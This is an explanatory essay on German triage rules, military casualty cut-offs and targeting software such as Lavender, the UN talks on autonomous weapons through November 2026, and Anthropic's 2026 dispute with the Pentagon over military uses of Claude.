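Many doctors thought this ban would force them to let people die whom they could have saved. Suppose all of a hospital's ventilators are in use, and five of the patients on them have deteriorated over the past ten days. Their doctors give each of the five a 10% chance of survival. Five new patients arrive, each with a 60% chance of survival with a ventilator and none without one. The second column of figures shows what happens if the doctors have misjudged both groups.

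| Expected survivors among the ten patients | Estimates correct (10% and 60%) | True chances closer (30% and 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| The first five keep their ventilators | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Doctors reassign the ventilators | 3 | 2 |
| Lives the ban costs | 2.5 | 0.5 |

If the doctors are right, the ban results in 2.5 more deaths on average. It also makes survival depend on the order of arrival. If all ten patients had arrived together with these chances, section 5c would have required doctors to choose the five with the 60% chance. A doctor who expects a surge may hesitate to give the last ventilator to a patient with poor odds, because nobody can take it back.

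The German Disability Council (Deutscher Behindertenrat), an alliance of disability associations, wants every state to keep the ban. In its paper of 22 April 2026, *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts (BVerfG)*, it argues that doctors must not end a treatment that still makes medical sense because someone else supposedly has better short-term odds of survival. The rule does not cover treatment that has become pointless, so the dispute is about patients with a small but real chance.

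These estimates may be wrong. If the true chance of recovery is 30% for patients on ventilators and 40% for those waiting, reassigning five ventilators would, on average, save a net half a life but take ventilators from 1.5 patients who would have recovered. SOFA has predicted poorly for COVID-19 patients about to go on a ventilator, which suggests that errors of this size are possible. Doctors can reply that they know much more about a patient after ten days of treatment than at the start. But a disabled patient who recovers more slowly might look like one who is not recovering.

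The Disability Council goes further than section 5c did. It accepts short-term survival as the only criterion for intensive care, but when several patients have a real chance, it would forbid doctors to compare their odds, because it sees a particular danger of discrimination in doing so. The Council doesn't explain in its paper how doctors should then choose. Suppose that each of 100 beds has two candidates, one with a 90% chance of survival and one with 20%. Choosing the likelier survivor would save about 90 people, while tossing a coin would save about 55. Those 35 extra deaths are a lot to accept for removing bias, especially as disabled patients would sometimes have the better odds.

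### The order of September 2025

Fourteen doctors, supported by the doctors' union Marburger Bund, challenged section 5c in the Federal Constitutional Court. They argued that it violated their freedom of conscience and their freedom to practise their profession. The court declared the section void in an order of 23 September 2025 (1 BvR 2284/23 and 1 BvR 2285/23), published that November.

The argument from conscience failed because the doctors had described their work in intensive care generally rather than any specific decision. They succeeded on professional freedom, which includes a doctor's choice of treatment and can be limited only by a law that parliament has the power to pass. Under the Basic Law, the 16 federal states have power over every subject not assigned to the federation, and the court found no federal power that covered triage.

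The federation can legislate against communicable diseases, but the court distinguished between fighting a pandemic and coping with its consequences, according to the Deutscher Behindertenrat's summary. Unlike a mask rule, which may reduce the number of people who fall ill, a triage rule only determines which of them get treatment. Two of the eight judges dissented.

The court's 2025 order decided only the question of federal power, whereas its 2006 judgment on hijacked airliners also rested on human dignity. The court did not examine whether the criteria, the two-doctor rule or the ban on ex-post triage were constitutional in substance. A state could therefore pass the same triage rules, though doctors could then challenge their substance.

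Bundesgesetzblatt's *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the official notice, voids all of section 5c, including the duties to document and report triage decisions. The annulment is retroactive, so in law the section never existed. No hospital appears to have had to use it before the annulment.

Doctors are no longer bound by section 5c, as Heuking's law firm note *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025) explains, but the annulment also affects their risk of prosecution. A doctor who disconnects one patient to save another is still subject to the general law on homicide. German criminal lawyers disagree about whether saving the second patient can justify the act, and the Ethics Council thought it could not.

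### Sixteen legislatures

The 2021 order still requires a legislature in Germany to protect disabled patients in a shortage. Because the annulment was retroactive, none has yet validly done so. Verfassungsblog's *Schutzpflicht mit 16 Adressaten* (2025) criticized the court for finding "the legislator" in breach of its duty in 2021, then deciding four years later that the federal parliament was not that legislator.

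The Library of Congress identifies two ways forward in the court's reasoning. Each state could pass its own version of section 5c, or the federal parliament could regulate the contracts between doctors and patients under equal treatment law. The second option would contradict parliament's stated aim in passing section 5c. Amending the Basic Law could also give the federation the missing power, but would require a two-thirds majority in both federal chambers.

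The Ärztekammer Bremen welcomed the annulment in *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025) on behalf of the state's doctors, two of whom had been among the complainants. In *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu Triage-Regelungen ist ein fatales Signal* (2025), the Disability Council called the decision a fatal signal and feared that protection would now depend on where a patient lives. The federal and state disability commissioners asked the states to agree on uniform rules immediately in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025).

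No state appears to have passed a triage law by December 2026. The Senat von Berlin (2025), the city-state's government, told its parliament on 24 November 2025 that it would work towards a rule coordinated among all the states, but that this needed further preparation. In another answer, it promised to bring the duty to protect disabled people into a joint draft. The conference of state health ministers (GMK) put a uniform approach to triage on its agenda for 2026.

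In *Menschenwürde garantieren* (2026), a motion of 20 January, Bremen's opposition Christian Democrats asked the state government for a triage bill or other binding rule without delay, and for an interim rule until the states agreed on common standards. They wanted no patient to be disadvantaged because of disability, age, chronic illness or origin. The motion names no criterion for doctors to use instead and does not mention ex-post triage, the part of section 5c that doctors and disability groups disagree about most.

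The states have a practical reason to coordinate their triage laws. During the pandemic, German hospitals sent intensive care patients across state borders when local beds ran short, and the Deutscher Behindertenrat wants binding rules for such transfers so that hospitals can avoid triage. If the laws differed, a transfer could take a patient from a hospital where doctors may not take away a ventilator to one where they may.

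## Limits on civilian deaths and targeting software, 2003 to 2026

The proportionality rule does not specify how many civilian deaths are excessive. Some armed forces have set their own casualty cut-off. A strike that would probably kill more civilians than this number needs higher approval or is forbidden. A cut-off is an explicit tradeoff, much like the points in a triage plan, though armed forces usually keep it secret. No treaty forbids cut-offs, but a strike below one is still unlawful if the civilian harm would be excessive.

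### How American planners estimate casualties

The US armed forces call their procedure collateral damage estimation. The account here follows the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) now teach a July 2024 edition in a five-day course. In the 2015 edition, planners had to answer five questions before a strike:

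1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected buildings within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would a different weapon or method reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Would the harm be excessive, and does a higher commander need to decide?

Analysts work through up to five levels. At each of the first four, they draw a hazard area around the target and check whether it contains anything civilian. The first level uses a radius large enough for almost any conventional weapon. Later levels use the radius of a particular weapon, then of one that explodes underground or inside the target. As soon as the hazard area contains nothing civilian, the analyst can usually rate the risk as low and stop. If civilian buildings remain inside it after the fourth level, the analyst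 estimates casualties:

casualty estimate = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

For people indoors, the casualty factor is 1 if any part of their building is in the inner half of the hazard radius and 0.25 if the building overlaps only the outer half.

Suppose a bomb aimed at a weapons store would affect 5,000 square feet of a neighbouring office building, all in the outer half. If the building holds 8 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 1 by night, the estimate is 10 casualties by day (5 × 8 × 0.25) and 2 by night (1.25, rounded up). With a cut-off of 5, the analyst would mark the strike "Night attack only". If every estimate exceeded the cut-off, the decision would go to the defense secretary or the president, unless they had delegated it.

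The method leaves out unpredictable passers-by, weapons that malfunction, and secondary explosions. When the target is a weapons store, a secondary explosion may be the greatest danger to people nearby. The Joint Chiefs warn analysts never to present the result as a precise count.

They also note that most incidents of unintended harm result from misidentifying the target. A casualty estimate cannot catch this error. If planners mistake a school for a barracks, they will count the civilians in the surrounding buildings but not those in the school.

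### Thirty civilians in Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly had to approve any strike expected to cause more than 30 civilian casualties, according to a Human Rights Watch report reprinted by the ICRC. Marc Garlasco, a former defense intelligence analyst, described almost the same limit in Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing up to 29 civilians*. He said planners could accept up to 29 civilian deaths in a strike on Saddam Hussein but had to ask Rumsfeld or President Bush at 30.

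Common Dreams' *How Many Civilian Deaths Are Acceptable* (2009) quotes a question in which Senator John Kerry put the limit at 50 civilian deaths. Kerry also said that Rumsfeld had approved more than 50 such strikes, so Kerry may have confused the number of strikes with the number of deaths.

Top officials seem to have given approval readily. Business Insider cites the journalist Andrew Cockburn, who found that they almost always granted it for important targets. The cut-off may still have saved lives if planners changed or dropped strikes to stay below 30, but no public figures show how often they did.

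The US military went on using cut-offs for another 15 years. The National's *How Israel moved its own goalposts on civilian deaths in Gaza bombings* (2024) gives a cut-off of 30 civilian deaths for an expected attack on Osama bin Laden. In Syria, the military matched the number of expected deaths to a commander's rank, as a former official explained in BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*.

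The Pentagon removed cut-off values for expected civilian deaths from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. It kept the estimates, and commanders may still set limits for particular operations. A more recent War on the Rocks critique of the war in Gaza describes an authorized threshold that expected civilian harm from an American strike must not exceed.

### The Gospel and Lavender

Most public information about Israel's targeting software comes from anonymous officers who spoke to *The New York Times* and +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site. Their accounts concern the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023.

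The Israeli military's Gospel software recommends buildings to bomb, including the homes of suspected militants, according to +972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory*. The military confirmed in November 2023 that it used the software to produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said that an AI system produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza, where officers had sometimes found only 50 a year. The military struck about 430 targets a day in the first 35 days of the new war, roughly three times the rate in 2021.

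The Lavender software marks people rather than buildings. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), published in the same magazine, draws on interviews with six intelligence officers. They said the software learns the characteristics of known militants, then rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they are to be a militant. Officers choose the rating above which someone becomes a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets had about 37,000 names. Another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home.

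About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the marked people by hand and judged that 90% had been marked correctly. Abraham's sources said the army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the evidence behind them. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

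An error rate of 10% would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked, and the true number could be higher. The check reportedly tested for affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its armed wing. The same officer said that on days with too few targets, his colleagues lowered the required rating, which would have added people with weaker evidence against them. He said the most common error occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son or brother. Checking for a man's voice could not catch this.

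### Up to 20 civilians in each strike

*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reports a *Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials and dozens of military records. The Israeli military had four risk levels, which allowed up to 0, 5, 10 or 20 civilian deaths per strike. An order at 1 p.m. on 7 October made the highest level the standard, and mid-ranking officers could use it even against the lowest-ranking fighters.

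The two investigations broadly agree on the limits:

| | Kingsley | Abraham |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | Often 0, sometimes 5, rarely 10 or more | 0 for low-ranking militants |
| First weeks of the war | 20 | 15 or 20; one officer recalled 15, then 5, then a higher number again |
| Later | From 5 November 2023, special permission to endanger more than 10 when striking low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat | Lower, with no figure given |
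| Senior commanders | More than 100 on a few occasions | More than 100 on several occasions |

On 8 October the high command also ruled that strikes could endanger no more than 500 civilians a day in total, enough for 25 strikes at the maximum of 20 civilians each. It removed this limit two days later.

A cut-off restrains officers only if they know roughly how many people are in the building. Kingsley reports that they often estimated this with a simple model. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate what share of the residents remained in each. Officers then assumed that the same share of a building's pre-war residents was still inside.

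On 16 November 2023 the military bombed a house on the edge of Gaza City in what it said was an attempt to destroy a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived there before the war. If a fifth of the neighbourhood's residents had remained, the model would have estimated that about three people were in the house, far below any of the higher limits. But 52 were there, because relatives had moved in, and at least 42 died, according to two survivors.

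American special operations officers warned their Israeli counterparts about the model that month. The Israeli military rarely counted the dead afterwards, so its officers had almost no way to check the model's accuracy.

### Denials and open questions

The Israeli military disputes much of this. The IDF told *The Guardian* that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist, and said analysts must independently verify every target. It told the *Times* that superiors would have overruled anyone who relied on Lavender alone. It acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October but said it had followed the law.

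The evidence for the looser limits is fairly strong, because the *Times* verified the orders with officers who knew their content and the military did not deny the change. The evidence on how Lavender works is weaker. Kingsley also describes it as a database, but Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli colonel described ranking people by their similarity to known militants and setting a threshold. The lecture is hard to reconcile with the military's denial, even if the colonel meant a different tool.

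The 20-second review probably happened in some units but not all. At least eight officers told the *Times* that the amount of checking varied, and three said that in some units a listing in Lavender was enough. Nobody outside the military has confirmed the 37,000 names or the 10% error rate, and it is unknown how many people died because the software marked the wrong person. UPI (2024) reported that the White House was looking into Israel's use of the tool, but no findings appear to have followed.

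### Ukraine and Iran

In Ukraine, the army uses a system called Delta to combine drone video, satellite images and soldiers' reports on one map. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said in early 2023 that his company's software was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine. After a pilot chooses the target, some Ukrainian drones steer themselves over the last stretch because Russian jamming often cuts the radio link. Much less is public about errors or any limits on civilian deaths.

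Hudson found that Palantir's Maven system supported almost all US strikes in the 2026 war in Iran, but supporting a strike could mean anything from supplying an image to proposing the target. The Pentagon does not appear to have published how often officers rejected the software's suggestions, or whether any casualty cut-off applied. It is also unclear what part, if any, the software played in the strike on the school in Minab.

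### A ceiling or an allowance

Defenders of cut-offs say that critics misunderstand what the cut-offs are for. The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting* argues that a cut-off restricts who may approve a strike and does not authorize officers to kill that number of civilians. Riskier strikes, it says, go to commanders with more experience and a wider view of the war. Sarah Holewinski, a former human rights adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, says in Defense Daily that without a number, nothing forces officers to discuss how many civilian deaths are acceptable.

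Critics fear that officers will treat a limit on civilian deaths as an allowance. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", officers could strike every target expected to kill five civilians or fewer. Another official recalled that in earlier operations, superiors approved strikes on houses with that rating only if a senior commander lived there. An officer told the magazine that in the later war "the principle of proportionality did not exist" in practice. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, similarly worried that officers might read the daily limit of 500 as a quota.

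The disagreement is largely about strikes expected to kill fewer civilians than the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 20, and a strike on a battalion commander is expected to kill 4 civilians while a strike on a lookout is expected to kill 18. The first may well be proportionate, but the second almost certainly isn't. An officer who weighs each case will reject the second, while one who treats the cut-off as permission will approve both. Setting a lower limit for less important targets, as Israel did in November 2023, reduces this problem but does not remove it.

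Cut-offs probably protect civilians by sending risky decisions to senior commanders, as The Cipher Brief argues. If so, raising the usual limit from 5 or less to 20 removed much of that protection. A limit on each strike also doesn't cap total civilian deaths, which depend on how many targets officers can find, and software has made finding them much faster.

### Courts and inquiries

No court, public inquiry or government appears to have imposed an outside limit on the casualty cut-offs that armed forces use. Israel's Supreme Court came closest in its December 2006 judgment on targeted killings, which held that officers must judge proportionality case by case. The court said that shooting a sniper on his porch could be lawful even if a neighbour died, but that bombing the building and harming scores of residents would not be. A blanket allowance of 20 civilian deaths for any low-ranking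 fighter is hard to reconcile with that judgment, but the court did not set a number or prohibit using one.

The International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants in November 2024 for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The warrants mainly concern the denial of food and other essentials to civilians, not casualty limits. Kingsley reported a month later that an Israeli military panel was investigating hundreds of strikes. The military had dismissed two officers over a drone strike on aid workers, but nobody faced charges over the air campaign.

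Public anger has sometimes changed what armed forces do. In 2002 Israel dropped a one-ton bomb on the home of Salah Shehade, head of Hamas's armed wing, killing him and 16 other people, including his wife and daughter. In 2003, after an outcry in Israel and abroad, the air force used a quarter-ton bomb against a meeting of senior Hamas leaders in a residential building. Officers had feared the smaller bomb would be too weak, and the leaders escaped.

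## The autonomous weapons talks, 2013 to 2026

A casualty cut-off limits the civilian deaths an officer may accept, but the officer still decides whether to strike. Since 2013, governments have been arguing about weapons that can attack without a person making that decision. Some of these weapons are decades old, such as the Phalanx gun on American warships, which can detect an incoming missile and fire at it by itself. Few people object to the Phalanx, because a missile has nobody inside and the crew can switch the gun off. The argument is over weapons that would search a wide area for targets, especially for people.

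### The campaign for a ban

Human Rights Watch called for a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons in November 2012, and the following April a coalition of charities launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. Christof Heyns, the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, then asked states to suspend work on such weapons until they had agreed on rules. In November 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) took up the subject.

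The CCW is a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols on particular weapons. A 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely, which encouraged campaigners to think autonomous weapons could be banned in the same way. But the parties, now 128, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

### What the Pentagon requires

The United States already had its own rule, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a human to approve every attack, though many people read it that way. American diplomats told the CCW in 2018 that the appropriate level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation, and that exercising it does not require manual control.

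A drone might, for example, circle over 20 square kilometres for two hours and attack any radar of a certain type. Its commander has judged that the area probably contains enemy radars and few civilians, and that this will stay true for the two hours. Nobody approves the individual strikes. The directive allows such a weapon if it passes realistic testing and two reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and one before it enters service.

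The directive exempts some weapons from senior review, including guns like Phalanx that defend ships and bases under human supervision. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive therefore sets a procedure for approving autonomous weapons but does not prohibit them. The Pentagon can rewrite it, though it must notify Congress of any change. A contract the Pentagon signed with OpenAI in February 2026 still cited the 2023 version.

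### Eleven principles and a Red Cross proposal

In 2019 the CCW's parties endorsed eleven guiding principles that a group of government experts had drawn up. Under these principles, for example, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. States should also review new weapons for legality, guard against terrorists acquiring them and avoid describing them as if they were human. The principles don't ban any particular weapon, which is probably why every party could accept them.

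The International Committee of the Red Cross went much further in May 2021. It proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would allow other autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent and a person can intervene, and would limit their targets and the duration, area and scale of their use.

Under the ban on targeting people, an autonomous drone could still attack a tank and kill its crew. The Red Cross (ICRC) repeated its practical reason for this distinction in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). A tank is a military object whatever it is doing, but a person may be a civilian, a wounded soldier or someone trying to surrender. A bus that carries troops in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon, so the Red Cross would restrict autonomous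 weapons to objects that are military by nature.

### Dignity, accountability and error

Heyns and other critics objected more fundamentally that killing by machine is wrong even if the machine has correctly identified a lawful target, because no person has considered whether that particular human being should die. A soldier taking aim can recognize a human being and decline to fire, but a machine compares sensor readings with a target profile, and the victim cannot plead with anyone. Germany's constitutional court reasoned somewhat similarly in 2006 when it held that shooting down a hijacked airliner would treat the passengers as objects.

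The usual reply to the dignity argument is that an artillery crew 20 kilometres away never sees its victims either. Critics of autonomous weapons can answer that the crew chose a place and a moment, whereas an autonomous weapon may select both. That difference is real but may not concern dignity, since the victim of a shell fired at coordinates receives no more consideration than the victim of an autonomous weapon. The dignity argument also applies to tank crews, whom the Red Cross's proposal would not protect.

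The accountability argument is that there may be nobody to punish when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow pointed out that the programmer may have warned of errors, the commander did not choose the victim, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. A soldier who shot a family in their car could stand trial, but if software mistook the car for a military vehicle, there might be nobody to convict. Commanders would then have less reason to be careful.

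Defenders reply that a commander who launches a weapon knowing it is unreliable is responsible for the result, and that the state owes compensation in any case. The argument about commanders works best when the weapon's faults are known. If its makers cannot explain why it attacked, a prosecutor will struggle to show that the commander should have expected the attack.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the best-known case against a ban. He argues that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed. It feels no anger or desire for revenge, and it could report soldiers who break the law. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about 10% of troops in Iraq admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging property needlessly. If machines would kill fewer civilians, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths,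 and it is hard to justify those deaths on the grounds that being killed by a person is more dignified. Arkin doesn't think existing machines are good enough, and has supported a moratorium until they are.

The comparison should cover the whole war, though, not a single attack. If soldiers make 100 attacks and 10% hit the wrong target, they make 10 mistakes. If machines cut the error rate to 4% but make 400 attacks, they make 16. Israel's use of targeting software has already shown how much faster an armed force can strike when targets are easy to find.

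Machines can also all make the same mistake. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean weekly, describes a hypothetical weapon that has learned to recognize a rifleman as a person holding something long and thin. It might attack civilians with umbrellas or crutches, and every copy would have the same fault. Arkin's argument therefore depends on tests under battlefield conditions, against an enemy who is trying to fool the software. The results of such tests, if they exist, are mostly secret.

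### A text that kept shrinking

The expert group tended to drop its boldest proposals on the last night of a session. In 2022 it spent most of a week negotiating what kinds of control were necessary, then deleted all of its conclusions on the subject because a few states refused them, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 10*. Moyes (2023) reports in *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* that the group agreed a year later that nobody may use a weapon incapable of complying with humanitarian law. Using such a weapon was already illegal, so states conceded little by agreeing.

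In late 2023 the CCW's parties gave the group three years to formulate "elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft and revised it after each round of talks. By September 2026 more than 70 states were willing to negotiate on the basis of this text, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

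The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers any combination of weapons and technology that can find, choose and fatally attack a target without a human operator intervening. A weapon that can do this meets the definition even if its designers meant it for something else.

Before the group adopted the definition, the chair explained its limits, according to a machine transcript published by the United Nations. A weapon can fall outside the definition if personnel have picked out a particular formation for it to attack, such as the four tanks on a certain bridge. If they tell it to attack any tank in the valley, it falls inside, because the weapon itself determines which tanks to attack. The Pentagon's directive similarly distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones,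 which attack only targets or groups that an operator has selected.

The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk! that the definition may be too loose about which components belong to a weapon. Earlier drafts required the parts of a weapon to be "functionally integrated", which excluded a weather station that merely sends data to a missile battery. The final wording requires only that they operate together. In a network where different sensors and programs contribute to each attack, nobody may be able to say beforehand which of them belong to the weapon or need a legal review.

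States agreed on the definition partly because the rest of the text demanded so little. 한겨레21 compared the final report with the draft of June 2026 and found that these clauses had gone:

| Subject | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| Effects | No use if users cannot anticipate and limit the weapon's effects as humanitarian law requires |
| Supply | No making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring of weapons that cannot comply with the law |
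| Understanding | States must be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how the weapon works |
| Mission | No significant change to targets or mission limits without human action or approval |
| Scale | A limit on the number of attacks a weapon makes by itself |
| Modification | A review when changes affect how the weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets |

The first deletion was the clause on effects. The American and Austrian delegations both thought that it added no new obligation. The Americans called it redundant because another clause already required compliance with international law, while Austria thought that it fully reflected existing law and could not see why anyone objected. Israel gave a better reason for removing it. The law, it argued, requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available, not an ability to foresee everything a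 weapon will do. The clause could have made a weapon's use unlawful solely because the weapon was unpredictable, but without it a prosecutor has to show that the commander's assessment was unreasonable.

Russia, India and Israel said that terms such as "traceability" were unclear. A delegate from the University of Nottingham defined traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and actions. An investigator would need roughly this after a mistaken attack, so removing the clause took away some of the best practical support for the accountability argument. Türkiye objected that absolute predictability was unrealistic for software that learns, and Pakistan replied that nobody had asked for absolute predictability.

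Most of what remains is existing law. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), prohibited weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, as well as attacks on civilians. These bans appear to have survived, but they apply to all weapons, not only autonomous ones.

Delegates argued over word order in the text on human control. The June draft called for "human judgment and control", while the final report has "control and human judgment". Pakistan had defined judgment as deciding whether a target is lawful and whether the civilian harm would be excessive, and control as the power to act on that decision by starting, changing or stopping an attack. Portugal, Pakistan and others feared that "control" without "human" in front of it might mean control by the machine itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) had also urged states to apply "human" to both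 terms.

Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control. Italy said that humans may exercise control indirectly. Under these readings, the drone that searches for radars would comply, as it does with the Pentagon's directive.

The drafts did little about bias. The December version said that states "should" take measures against unintended bias in weapons, including their data, and against people's tendency to trust machines too readily. It didn't ban weapons from using age, sex or ethnicity to choose targets, whereas Germany's Road Traffic Act bans driverless cars from weighing lives by such features.

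The drafts also did not ban weapons that target people. In August, the ICRC complained that the restriction limiting targets to objects that are military by nature had been dropped by July. It proposed restoring that restriction and adding a ban on weapons that target people, but the changes made in the final session mostly removed safeguards.

Austria told a preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on applying human control in practice. The American delegation called the text's explanation of control and human judgment a critical advance. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued, much as Arkin had, that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war.

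### Geneva, November 2026

On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for negotiations on "an instrument", nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). This was easy to support because an instrument could be a set of voluntary guidelines. By the middle of the CCW's review conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but a single objection was enough to stop them.

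The conference opened on 16 November with several proposed timetables. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, who chaired the relevant committee, had suggested 30 days spread over 2027 and 2028. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

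Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. The other delegations held informal talks to get around this. Russia was the most obstructive state, but two EU diplomats said that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a mix of binding and voluntary rules.

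The delegates finished shortly before dawn on Saturday 21 November with an agreement "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The experts will report back in 2028. A Brazilian diplomat said that Brazil, Austria and other supporters of a treaty softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

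ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but admitted that one could see the glass as half empty. The case for optimism is that the states most likely to build these weapons are still taking part in the talks. But they also kept their veto, and the CCW has not produced a new protocol since 2003. A deadline to report puts little pressure on a state that would be content with no agreement.

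### The landmine precedent

Campaigners have bypassed the CCW before. In 1996 its parties restricted landmines more tightly but would not ban them, so Canada invited willing states to write a separate treaty. They finished it within 14 months, and 122 of them signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China did not join. Members have since destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and for years even most non-members avoided laying new ones.

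An anti-personnel mine is arguably the simplest autonomous weapon, since the victim's footstep triggers it. The Ottawa treaty defines it as a mine set off by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person. In August 2026, the Red Cross used the same phrase in its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

But the treaty has weakened since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they would leave, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and their governments argued that they could not give up a weapon that Russia uses freely. The treaty requires only six months' notice, but a state at war cannot leave until the war ends. Ukraine instead announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, which the treaty does not provide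 for.

A treaty on autonomous weapons without the great powers would probably face the same pressure sooner. By 1997 many generals considered mines dispensable, whereas armed forces are now building their plans around drones. Stanciuc notes that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. Compliance would also be harder to check. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but a software update could remove a drone's need for a pilot's approval.

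States that took the Ottawa route could still ban the weapons they do not yet depend on, such as those that target people, and make them harder to export or defend in public. Not every supporter of a treaty wants to take this route. South Africa, which favours negotiations, has warned against moving the talks elsewhere because a separate treaty might deepen the divisions between states.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

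In 2026 the most prominent prohibition on autonomous weapons in the United States came from Anthropic, the supplier of the AI model Claude. Anthropic had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts permit "any lawful use", and in February he gave Anthropic a deadline to agree.

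Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. He objected to autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability rather than dignity, saying they might one day prove critical to national defence but that today's AI models were not dependable enough to run them. A prohibition on this ground would lapse once the models improved.

The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either use and that an elected government, not a company, should decide how to fight within the law. The second point is serious, since few people would want a software firm to be able to veto military operations. But a firm that declines to sell for one purpose cannot veto them if the customer can buy elsewhere, as the Pentagon could.

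On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night. Its published terms bar the military from using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment rather than control, this clause may exclude very little. OpenAI argued that running its models only on cloud servers, and not inside weapons, was a second safeguard.

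Anthropic's prohibition was narrow. Neither of the company's two exceptions covered software that proposes targets to a human. *The Washington Post* reported in March that Claude, running inside Palantir's Maven system, was helping American planners choose targets in Iran.

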